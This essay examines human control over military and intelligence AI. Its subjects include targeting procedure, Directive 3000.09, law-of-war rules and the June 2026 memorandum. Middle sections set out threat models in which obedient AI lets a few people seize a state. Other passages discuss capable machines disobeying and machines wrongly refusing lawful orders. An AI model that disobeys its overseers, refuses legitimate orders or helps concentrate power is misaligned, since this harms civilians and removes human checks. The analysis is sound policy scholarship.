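# Human control over national-security AI that has no moral judgement, and the safeguards used for earlier dangerous technologies

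## What national-security AI does and what it means to say it has no moral judgement

National-security AI is software that armed forces and intelligence agencies use to sort what their sensors collect, plan operations, attack or defend computer networks, and find and strike targets. Much of it is never used with weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a study of public opinion, sorts military uses by whether the system takes a direct part in lethal force and how much of the decision people hand over to it. A program that schedules truck repairs scores low on both, while a drone that picks out and kills a person with nobody watching scores as high as possible on both.

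American forces already rely on software that lies between these extremes. In the 2026 war with Iran, they used AI to help send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours, according to a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. A reporter authenticated the declaration for Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Every regional US command uses the Maven Smart System, which displays the battlefield on a digital map, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in December officials set deadlines for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed only two months earlier.

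Analysts, lawyers, commanders and crews used to do nearly all the work that leads up to an attack, and any of them could in principle object. When software takes over part of that work, it may replace someone who could have objected. Whether people can keep control of machines that have no moral judgement therefore depends on which part of the work the machines do and on what moral judgement is.

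### One target, from discovery to review

Suppose a drone's camera picks up a truck at the edge of a town, with a rocket launcher under its tarpaulin that shelled an allied base the day before. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which the Pentagon has since revised, lists six steps for a target that turns up at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. For the truck, this means people have to find it, identify it, assess what an attack would do, approve the attack, strike, and review the result.

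Finding means noticing something that deserves a closer look. At this point the truck is only a candidate, and analysts may drop it, keep watching it, or enter it on a no-strike list. To identify it, they point more sensors at it, confirm that it is a launcher, locate it precisely and estimate how long it will stay there. Somebody then has to keep it in view. If the drone loses the truck behind a row of houses, the crew has to identify it again and may have to search for it again.

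The manual's single step "target" covers both the assessment and the approval, and it involves most of the judgement. Staff check whether attacking the truck would comply with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the standing orders on when troops may use force. They choose a weapon and estimate the collateral damage, meaning the harm to nearby civilians and their property. Someone with the authority then approves or rejects the strike. If it is approved, a crew carries it out, and analysts look at the wreck and recommend whether to attack again.

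A decision-support system takes over work in the early steps. It can search hours of video for trucks of the right shape, match one of them to yesterday's launch site, rank it against forty other candidates and propose an aircraft and a bomb. A person still makes the formal decision. Part of the attraction is that the system can go through information that analysts don't have time to review. Joseph Votel, the retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that shortens the work further.

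The initiative may also be shifting from people to AI. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relayed a Bloomberg report on a new edition of the joint targeting manual, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. A human operator starts every action under the older procedure, but under the new one AI could start some steps while a person supervises. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own. Both accounts can be true, because a person may approve every strike yet see only the targets that the software has put forward.

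US policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by the role of the human operator rather than by how advanced the technology is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. An example is a missile that steers itself to a truck the pilot chose. An operator-supervised weapon selects and attacks targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further human action. Writers often call these three arrangements human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop.

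| Step | Decision-support system | Operator-supervised weapon | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Software searches, analysts look at what it flags | Weapon searches | Weapon searches |
| Identify | Software proposes, a person confirms | Weapon identifies, operator can watch | Weapon identifies |
| Assess | Software estimates harm, staff judge it | People judge likely harm before launch; operator may judge again | People judge likely harm before launch |
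| Approve | A person approves each target | People approve the mission; operator can halt an attack | People approve the mission |
| Strike | A crew, or a weapon the crew sends | Weapon | Weapon |
| Review | Software compares images, staff decide what follows | Staff | Staff |

Autonomous weapons are older than the current interest in AI. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel, pointed out to Task & Purpose that a landmine is a crude one, which cannot tell friend from foe once it is in the ground. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that searches for enemy radars and dives on them, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A recent example is the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can reportedly select and hit targets without a radio link.

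A weapon's category depends on more than its hardware. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, but the company has advertised it as supervised by an operator. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator in practice makes the final decision on each target. The same aircraft could therefore belong in different categories depending on its users' orders, and a policy change could quickly move it from one to another.

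The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one, because the commander selected a formation that no longer exists. If the drones keep searching, it is hard to say that a person chose what they hit.

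Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force, at the far right of the table, had the least support in every country. But the software that American commanders describe using in Iran belongs in the decision-support column. The directive's categories do not cover this software because it is not a weapon. It therefore matters a great deal what the person in the "approve" row has to decide.

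### What the law asks of an attack

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of the laws of war, names three rules in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI. It holds that they bind any use of force, whether or not a computer is involved. The treaty that sets them out most fully is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

- *Distinction*: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
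- *Proportionality*: they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- *Precautions*: they must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that spare civilians, and call the attack off if it turns out to break either of the other rules.

Distinction seems the task best suited to a machine, since a camera can pick up the differences between a launcher and a bread van. People are harder to classify, because a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer or a fighter who is trying to surrender. Precautions depend heavily on time. In April 1999 a NATO aircraft launched a bomb at a railway bridge in Serbia, and a passenger train came onto the bridge while the bomb was in flight. At least ten people died. The committee that reviewed the air campaign for the ICTY, the United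 Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, thought that whoever controlled the weapon had probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react. It found no sufficient basis for investigating the first bomb, but its members disagreed about the second, which the crew aimed at the other end of the bridge and which also struck the train.

Proportionality is a different sort of task. Suppose the driver of the truck in the earlier example parks beside a bakery where people are queuing. The software reports that a strike now would kill four to six civilians, that the launcher will leave in about ten minutes, and that it still has rockets aboard. If all of this is correct, is the expected harm excessive?

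Further measurement will not settle that. The commander has to decide how much the loss of this launcher matters to the campaign, whether a later chance is likely enough to wait for, and whether a ground patrol could take it on the road, at some risk to her own soldiers. If the queue were the same but the crew were about to fire on a barracks where 300 soldiers are asleep, the estimate of civilian deaths would not change, but the right answer might well be different.

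The same committee explained why when it wrote that, in applying proportionality, "the comparison is often between unlike quantities and values". It listed questions that the principle leaves open, including what relative value to give to military advantage and to injured civilians, what to include in the sum, and how far commanders must expose their own troops to protect bystanders. It doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same weights. Its standard was the judgement of a "reasonable military commander", and it expected such commanders to agree in many cases, though not in the close ones. For example, an army may not bomb a refugee camp because the people in it knit socks for soldiers, but it does not have to spare an ammunition dump because a farmer is ploughing nearby.

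The bakery example may understate how much of this work machines should do. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that AI will make some of the vaguer elements of all three rules more objective. That seems right for the factual inputs, and an honest commander will want a better count of the people in the queue. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff treated the collateral damage estimate as informing the commander's application of proportionality, so the commander still has to apply the rule.

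An army could go further and decide beforehand how many civilian deaths to accept for each kind of target, for example by forbidding any strike on a launcher that would probably kill more than three civilians. A computer can easily apply that rule, but an official has already done the weighing, for launchers in general and without knowing about the bakery or the barracks.

### Rules, words and caring

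Moral judgement here means the capacity to weigh what is right in a particular case, to care about the result, and to refuse for that reason. The commander exercises it if she looks at the queue, decides that destroying the launcher is not worth those lives, and spares it even though her superiors want it destroyed. People discussing military AI often confuse this capacity with two others that a machine can have without it.

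A program can follow rules without having moral judgement. One that blocks every strike within 200 metres of a listed hospital follows its rule more reliably than a tired officer would. But if the doctors moved their patients to a school last night, the program will protect the empty hospital and leave the school exposed, because it has the list but no access to the list's purpose.

The other is producing moral reasoning in words. A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, can take the facts about the bakery and write a competent memorandum on proportionality that raises the option of the ground patrol and makes a recommendation. A staff officer might find it useful, and perhaps better than what colleagues wrote. But a good memorandum can come from a writer who is completely indifferent to who dies, and people have written well-argued defences of terrible things.

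Caring about the outcome is harder to define. People show it when, without being told to, they look at the video again, lose sleep, or refuse an order even when it hurts them.

A target classifier, the component that labels objects in an image, does none of these things. It turns pixels into a label and a score, such as "launcher, 0.92". Any rules about how to act on that score are in other software or in people's orders. Even if one of its labels is "civilian", the label marks a pattern in the training images and does not by itself protect anyone. Few people would dispute that such a system has no moral judgement.

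The premise that national-security AI has no moral judgement is open to dispute for language models. They can follow rules and reason about ethics in words, and their developers can train them to refuse requests, which is the outward part of moral judgement. People disagree about whether a model refuses because the outcome matters to it. A sceptic will say that training produced the refusal, that the model has nothing at stake, and that different training would have made it comply. One reply is that upbringing and drill produce human consciences too. On this view, if a system picks out the morally relevant facts in unfamiliar cases and acts on them steadily under pressure, requiring inner concern as well means requiring something that no commander can inspect in her own soldiers either.

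The sceptic probably has the stronger case at present, since a fluent answer is weak evidence of concern in a system that learned from a vast amount of human writing about concern. The question is still open, but it may matter less for the control of weapons than it first appears. A commander can test how reliably a model refuses wrongful requests, but not whether it minds them. Legal responsibility does not depend on the answer either, because in the ICRC's account humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force.

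### Two dangers

A machine without moral judgement can do harm by mistake. For example, its software might label a bread van a launcher, and people could die as a result. The Pentagon calls such an event an "unintended engagement". Its 2012 definition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covers force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The causes it lists include coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys, cyber attack and unforeseen battlefield situations.

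That definition takes the operators' intention as its standard. Now suppose the commander orders the destruction of the bakery itself, so that the town will go hungry and its people will leave. Starving civilians as a method of warfare is a crime. The software finds the right building, predicts the blast correctly and guides the bomb through the roof. Nothing has malfunctioned, and no unintended engagement has taken place. The danger here is a wrongful authorised order, which is an unlawful or immoral order from someone with the authority to give it. A human crew might have balked at the order, but a classifier and a guidance system have no moral judgement that could lead them to refuse it.

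The remedy for each danger can worsen the other. Better sensors and more testing reduce mistakes, but they also make a wrongful order easier to carry out. A machine that can refuse orders offers some protection against wrongful ones, but it may also mistakenly refuse a lawful order during a rocket attack. Both dangers can be present in the same case. If a commander knows that her classifier mistakes one bread van in ten for a launcher and still uses it in a crowded town, she commits a wrong even though the machine makes the error.

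Theft and hijacking raise the separate problem of unauthorised use, in which someone without lawful authority gains control of the weapon. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designers to build in protection against tampering and cyber attack, in proportion to the possible consequences of unauthorised interference. These measures check who is giving the order, so the commander who wants the bakery destroyed would pass them.

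## The view that a machine without a conscience needs safeguards outside it

Some of the people whose work the software has taken over might have stopped the commander who wants the bakery destroyed. Critics of military AI conclude that an external safeguard has to replace those people. An external safeguard is a lock, procedure, rule or institution outside the machine that limits what the machine can do, whatever it computes. The version of their argument below combines points from several writers.

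1. A decision to use force requires someone to weigh what is right in the particular case.
2. A machine pursues whatever purpose people give it and does not care about the result, so it cannot do that weighing.
3. In a human chain of command, an order takes effect only if a number of people cooperate, and each of them can refuse.
4. A machine that does those people's work removes their chance to refuse.
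5. Therefore something outside the machine has to do what their judgement and their refusals used to do.

Premises 1 and 2 are about judgement, while 3 and 4 are about power, and a reader can accept one pair and doubt the other. The conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that refusals did more good than harm. However, soldiers can refuse humane orders as well as cruel ones, and how often they refuse wrongful orders is an empirical question. The second is that engineers cannot build an adequate substitute for a conscience into the machine.

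### Fast machines and calculating ones

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave an early version of premise 2. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can produce things its makers did not put into it, so they may not always be able to step in and correct it. His example was a program that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, was clearly better than the man who had programmed it.

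Wiener worried more about machines' speed than their skill. People may be able to understand everything a machine does, but only when it is too late to act, as when a driver reacts after the car has hit the wall. He compared them to patients with ataxia, who have working muscles but cannot stand because they don't feel where their limbs are. An operator with a working off switch has the same problem if she can't tell when to press it.

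Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day control the button in a nuclear war. The makers of such a machine would have to train it on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country. He concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

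Wiener's advice guards against error but not against a wrongful order. The commander who wants the town to starve really does desire the bakery's destruction, so a machine that destroys it for her meets Wiener's condition. Wiener also doubted that capable machines would stay obedient. He argued that slave owners wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, and that nobody can have both completely. If he was right, premise 2 holds only for the simpler machines, and people need outside safeguards against the cleverer ones for a different reason, which is that they might disobey.

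Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, came to the subject through ELIZA, his program that imitated a psychotherapist in a first interview with a patient. He saw it as the solution to a limited problem, but Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, recounts that many people took it for a general solution to getting computers to understand language. According to Just Tech's summary of his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which is calculation that someone can program, from choosing, which comes from judgement. Judgement can take in emotions and other things that do not reduce to mathematics. He accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible, but held that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers would always lack compassion and wisdom.

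One of Weizenbaum's own stories, recounted in the University of St Andrews' notes on his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, poses a problem for premise 3. During the Vietnam War, a group of scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but did not feel strongly enough to oppose it on moral grounds. They instead suggested the widespread use of landmines, which are crude autonomous weapons. These scientists had consciences and the military listened to them, yet they offered it a better calculation rather than a moral objection.

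### Delegating the decision to kill

Half a century after Wiener's article, armed drones had made the question practical. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who had co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, tried to give the argument a basis in law. He started from how armies delegate the authority to use force. A general can pass it to a colonel, and the colonel to a captain, but each must pass it to a responsible person and supervise that person. Asaro argued that a machine cannot be responsible for anything, so nobody can pass the authority to a machine. He inferred a duty not to let machines start using lethal force unless a human has judged it legitimate "in each and every case".

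Asaro separates the empirical question of whether a machine could perform acceptably from the moral question of whether it should make the decision at all. If a machine turned out to be better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, he says, it could advise the soldier instead of replacing him. This seems right wherever the soldier has time to take advice. It doesn't help a ship's crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile, and Asaro allowed that a treaty might exempt some borderline cases, such as defences against ballistic missiles.

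He also saw that adding a person to the process is not enough. Someone with little training who faces a list of targets and a button, he wrote, "may be no better than an automaton". The person needs training, information and time to deliberate, and must be accountable for the result. By that standard, an army that uses a decision-support system could break the duty even if a human approves every strike.

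Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, took the case to the Human Rights Council a year later. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) conceded that robots would not kill out of revenge, panic or prejudice, that they do not rape, and that they can record what they do. But he wrote that they have no compassion or intuition, and he was concerned that they might not be able to tell a legal order from an illegal one.

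Heyns then asked whether it might be wrong to let machines decide whom to kill even if they saved lives overall. If so, he held, no level of technical performance could justify using them. His reason was that a human being ought to make the decision and bear the moral burden of each death. He told the Council, "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

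Heyns's point about minimum standards is easier to accept than the absolute principle. A weapon built to comply with the law can, at best, meet the law's minimum. The law lets a sniper shoot an enemy soldier who is bathing in a river, but a human sniper may decide not to shoot. Heyns feared that armies would lose this sort of mercy without noticing, because no test of legal compliance would measure it.

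He asked states to adopt national moratoria on such weapons. The campaign for a treaty continues. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

### Seizing a state without accomplices

Heyns noted in passing that governments could turn these weapons on their own people, and repeated a remark that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. A ruler who distrusts his army might prefer robots for that reason.

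*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that relying on soldiers, police and intelligence officers restrains governments in two ways. If a government does too much harm to the population these people come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others overthrow it. They can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints, and AI surveillance might also let a government break up protests before they grow large enough to matter.

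In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the same reasoning to coups, arguing that obedient AI could let a few people seize a state without the soldiers and officials whom plotters once needed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) makes a similar argument and adds that governments know little about the systems AI companies use internally, so plotters with access to those systems could act quickly and in secret.

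A coup is more likely to go ahead if it needs fewer people to cooperate. Suppose, for illustration, that a coup needs 50 people, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing, and that one refusal would stop it. The chance that all of them go along is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. If machines do the work of 45 of them, the chance rises to 0.95 to the power of 5, or about 77%.

In practice, soldiers watch one another, so their refusals are not independent. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how AI could undermine civilian control, draws on research that treats coups as a matter of coordination and expectations. Units are more likely to comply if the plotters already seem to be in control. If fifty people all expect a coup to succeed, its odds may therefore be much better than 8%, and machines would then add less to the plotters' chances than the simple calculation suggests.

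There are reasons for caution about this forecast. A drone force still needs people to fuel, arm and repair it, and they can refuse too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* considers a coup less plausible than a quieter change in which officials keep signing the orders while the computer systems determine which options they can choose from.

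### Safeguards against error and against orders

Tests, locks and limits protect people against mistakes and thieves, but they would do little to protect the bakery. The software would pass its tests, and a coded lock would open for the commander. A limit on where the weapon can strike may help, but only if someone else sets it and the commander cannot change it.

Only people outside the commander's control can stop her. A second officer from outside her command could have to consent to the strike, or a military lawyer could have the power to veto it. The technician who loads the target's coordinates could have a legal right to refuse. A court could also try her afterwards, which may deter later commanders, although it would be too late to save the bakery.

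Automation could help provide the evidence a court needs. Heyns suggested that states could require recording devices on autonomous weapons and a review of the footage after every lethal use. Such footage would be useful because human units sometimes cover up for their members, but someone has to keep the commander from deleting it.

Rulers have long guarded against coups by splitting their armed forces into rival bodies so that none can take over alone, which political scientists call counterbalancing. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, the digital equivalent works only if no single coalition can block every path by which the rightful authorities could regain control. Checking for such a coalition is what mathematicians call a hitting-set problem.

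Suppose a minister, a court and a parliament can each order a drone force to stop, but all three orders reach the drones through the same cloud service. A plotter can block an order by controlling either the institution that issues it or the service that carries it. One system administrator at the cloud service can therefore block all three orders, even though the constitution divides the power among three institutions. If the court gets its own radio link to the drones, the plotter also has to control the link or the court.

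An officer with a veto, like a machine that can refuse, may also block a lawful order. American policy currently puts more weight on obedience. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to make its AI reliable, steerable, controllable and accountable. He also gave it 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI follows the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). These aims make sense if the danger is a malfunction or a hijacking, but a more obedient machine makes things worse if the wrongful order comes from the top of the chain.

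*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI that controls dangerous weapons can allow the kind of human disobedience that mattered in the history of nuclear weapons. It suggests that if such disobedience would be too risky, people should question whether to build these systems at all.

### If the machine behaves well, does conscience matter?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a component that would block any action the law of war forbids. If it worked, people queuing at a bakery would be spared an unlawful bombing whether or not the machine had a conscience, so its lack of one would seem to be only a philosophical concern.

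Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, replied that these weapons would probably not comply with the law reliably, because human reason and judgement are so hard to program. But that is a prediction about engineering, and it looks less secure now that language models can write competent legal analysis.

A better reply is that behaviour is what counts, so it matters who controls it. An army can drill its soldiers, but it cannot quickly change the consciences they got from their parents, friends and churches. A machine's refusals, however, depend on training and settings that its owner may be able to change. A government that wants the bakery destroyed could switch the governor off, retrain the system or buy one that never refuses. Testing will not reveal such changes in advance, because a test shows only how the current version behaves.

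So the objection succeeds against part of premise 2, since a machine might behave well without caring. It weakens the conclusion less, because good behaviour protects people from a wrongful order only if the person giving the order cannot remove that behaviour, and preventing her from doing so requires some safeguard outside the machine.

### A shell has no conscience either

Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, opened a reply to Human Rights Watch with Seneca's remark that a sword is only a tool in the killer's hands. The remark suggests an objection to this whole line of thought. Artillery shells have never had consciences, and nobody concludes from this that they violate human dignity.

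The objection seriously weakens the dignity argument. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow connects the case against autonomous weapons with respect for the people they target, and Heyns repeated Sparrow's comparison of killing by such weapons to the extermination of vermin. But the law allows a gun crew to shell a wood and kill soldiers whom nobody has seen or considered as individuals. A human soldier who shoots a man out of hatred also shows him little respect.

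Asaro's argument can answer the objection because it requires a human decision about each use of force, not about each victim. The gun crew made such a decision when it chose to shell that wood at that hour. If an officer sends a weapon to hunt across a whole district for a day, it may carry out attacks that no person decided on. This difference is real but one of degree, since a weapon that searches one field for two minutes differs little from a shell. Dignity is therefore a better reason to limit the area and duration of autonomous attacks than to ban all autonomous weapons.

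Two law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, complained that people simply accept the principle behind the ban or don't. Asaro answered that the principle is already implicit in the law of war, which assumes human combatants and requires them to deliberate. His answer is only partly convincing, since the Geneva Conventions may have been written for human beings only because there were no other combatants in 1949.

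The argument from lost refusal does not have the same weakness. A shell has no conscience, but the crew that fires it does. If a general orders a battery to fire on a crowded square in his own capital, he depends on dozens of people, any of whom may refuse. If he can launch a swarm of drones by himself, he depends on far fewer. The argument depends on how many people capable of refusing stand between the order and the victims. Long-range missiles had already reduced that number before AI. A decision-support system can reduce it further, even with every gun crew still in place, if it replaces the analyst who would have noticed civilians queuing outside a bakery in the target area.

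## The view that command responsibility and existing law are enough

Defenders of current American policy also start from the artillery shell, but they argue that it needs no conscience because the officer who orders the gun to fire answers for what it hits. They see an armed drone or a targeting program as a more complicated tool that somebody still chooses to use. A defence official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

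People who hold this view can accept that machines have no moral judgement, and some might prefer it, because an officer whose software plainly decides nothing is still to blame for the strikes she orders. If she could say that the software had weighed the expected deaths and approved the strike, she would have an excuse that no officer has now.

### The case for relying on commanders

The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions bind the people who plan or decide on an attack, whatever weapon they use. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol must also check whether a new weapon would break the law before they use it. The United States has not joined, but its own policy requires similar reviews. On this view, a special ban would achieve little, because existing law already prohibits sending an autonomous weapon into a town if it cannot tell a launcher from a bread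 van. Banning a weapon that can tell them apart would take a lawful weapon away from commanders and perhaps leave them with a less discriminating one.

The case is strongest for defence against fast attacks. Suppose a ship's radar picks up eight supersonic missiles 28 kilometres away, each flying at 850 metres a second. They will arrive in about 33 seconds, so an officer who has to approve each interception separately has about four seconds for each, less the time the ship's own missiles need to reach them. She would approve each one without judging it. Her judgement comes earlier, when she decides the ship is in danger and switches the system to automatic. The US Navy has used a gun called Phalanx in this way since 1980. Its targets are usually missiles, so using it seldom involves a choice like the one at the bakery, although it could still fire on a friendly aircraft.

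Defenders also argue that better machines can spare civilians. In 1999, for instance, a bomb that could recognise a train might have turned away from the Serbian railway bridge faster than a person could react.

But this argument is about the harm from each attack, and total harm also depends on the number of attacks. If better software halves the average civilian deaths per strike but lets staff approve three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. With AI's help, American forces in Iran struck roughly one target every three minutes. Nobody can tell from the accuracy of the weapons alone whether a slower campaign would have killed more civilians or fewer.

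### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the new version seemed designed to help bring such weapons into the arsenal. Both descriptions can be true because the directive is mainly a procedure for approving weapons.

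The central rule of the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate levels", but its more detailed requirements give some idea of what the phrase involves.

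If the army wants a drone that searches a stretch of road for rocket launchers and attacks any it finds, testers have to establish that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to fool it. If the drone can't finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for more input. The operator needs a clear display of what the drone will do and what she has to do, and a clear procedure for switching its functions on and off. The army has to train her and certify that training. Whoever authorises, directs or operates the drone must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

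None of this requires a person to approve the attack on a particular launcher. Reviewers check that the design allows human judgement when people plan the mission and use the weapon, so a careful decision about which road to search, and for how long, might satisfy them. The official who spoke to NOTUS also claimed that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop", which is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

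The standard is deliberately vague because the right level of human judgement depends on the situation. A level that is sensible when a ship faces eight incoming missiles would be reckless when the target is a truck beside a bakery. A single fixed rule would either leave the ship too little time to defend itself or endanger the people queuing at the bakery. But the directive therefore sets no minimum. An official who thinks that approving a day-long hunt across a whole district is enough judgement would not clearly be breaking it.

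A weapon that selects its own targets normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They consider the risks to people and objects that are not targets, the test plans and later the results, and a legal review. If the developers later make a substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission or intended targets, it may need both approvals again.

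Supervision by an operator does not by itself exempt a weapon from this review. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones, and only if they fire at equipment rather than people. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, and autonomous ones that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. In practice, the rules work out like this:

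| Weapon and use | Needs senior review? |
|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a truck the pilot selected | No |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship | No |
| Supervised gun that picks out and fires on people approaching a base | Yes |
| Supervised drone that searches a road for launchers and attacks them | Yes |
| Unsupervised drone that does the same | Yes |
| Landmine | No, the directive does not apply |
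| Separate program that ranks targets for staff to approve | No, the directive does not apply |

The lighter treatment for defensive weapons fits the argument about time well. The review can also stop a careless programme, because several officials with different jobs have to agree. However, the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. He and all the reviewers serve under the president, so the review offers little protection if the president wants a weapon for a wrongful purpose.

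### Software that is not a weapon

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers functions such as finding possible targets, pointing them out to an operator and ranking them, but only if the weapon system performs them. Oddly, if a separate program does the same work and staff pass its coordinates to the crew of an ordinary bomber, neither the program nor the bomb goes to the three officials, because the program is not a weapon and a person chose the bomb's target.

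Early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school, according to NOTUS. The school was labelled a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. Even a very thorough review of the missile would have missed that error.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that merges sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security more cautiously recommends that the Pentagon update its definitions rather than overhaul them. A very broad definition would overwhelm reviewers, since maps and spreadsheets also help staff choose targets. A narrower rule could cover only programs that propose or rank targets. Those programs do much of the work analysts used to do, so it is hard to see why a homing drone should get more scrutiny than they do.

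### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 5 June 2026) covers AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies, including software that the directive leaves out. It requires their systems to be "steerable" and "controllable", among other things. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues "a given set of objectives", and controllability as the ability to monitor a system's actions and their results, and to "take corrective action as needed".

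Neither definition limits what the objectives may be. Software that reliably destroys the bakery on command is steerable, and if the bomb starts to drift towards an empty field, a controllable system lets the crew guide it back towards the bakery.

The memorandum defines the chain of command as the people through whom authority runs "to accomplish a lawful objective". On a literal reading, this definition excludes an order to starve a town. A subordinate could cite it to justify refusing such an order, but the memorandum sets up no procedure for deciding who is right when a commander insists the order is lawful.

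The memorandum's accountability clause is also narrower than the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) suggests with its promise of clear lines of accountability. The clause makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for meeting the obligations in the same paragraph, which concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. A commander's duty to civilians abroad comes from other sources, mainly the law of war and military law. The memorandum also creates no legal rights, so nobody can go to court to enforce it. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

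The memorandum followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on the use of its models. It tells agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. These rules make sense if commanders are to answer for the use of AI, since they can hardly answer for a system that somebody else can switch off during a battle, but they also remove one more party who might have refused to go along with a particular use.

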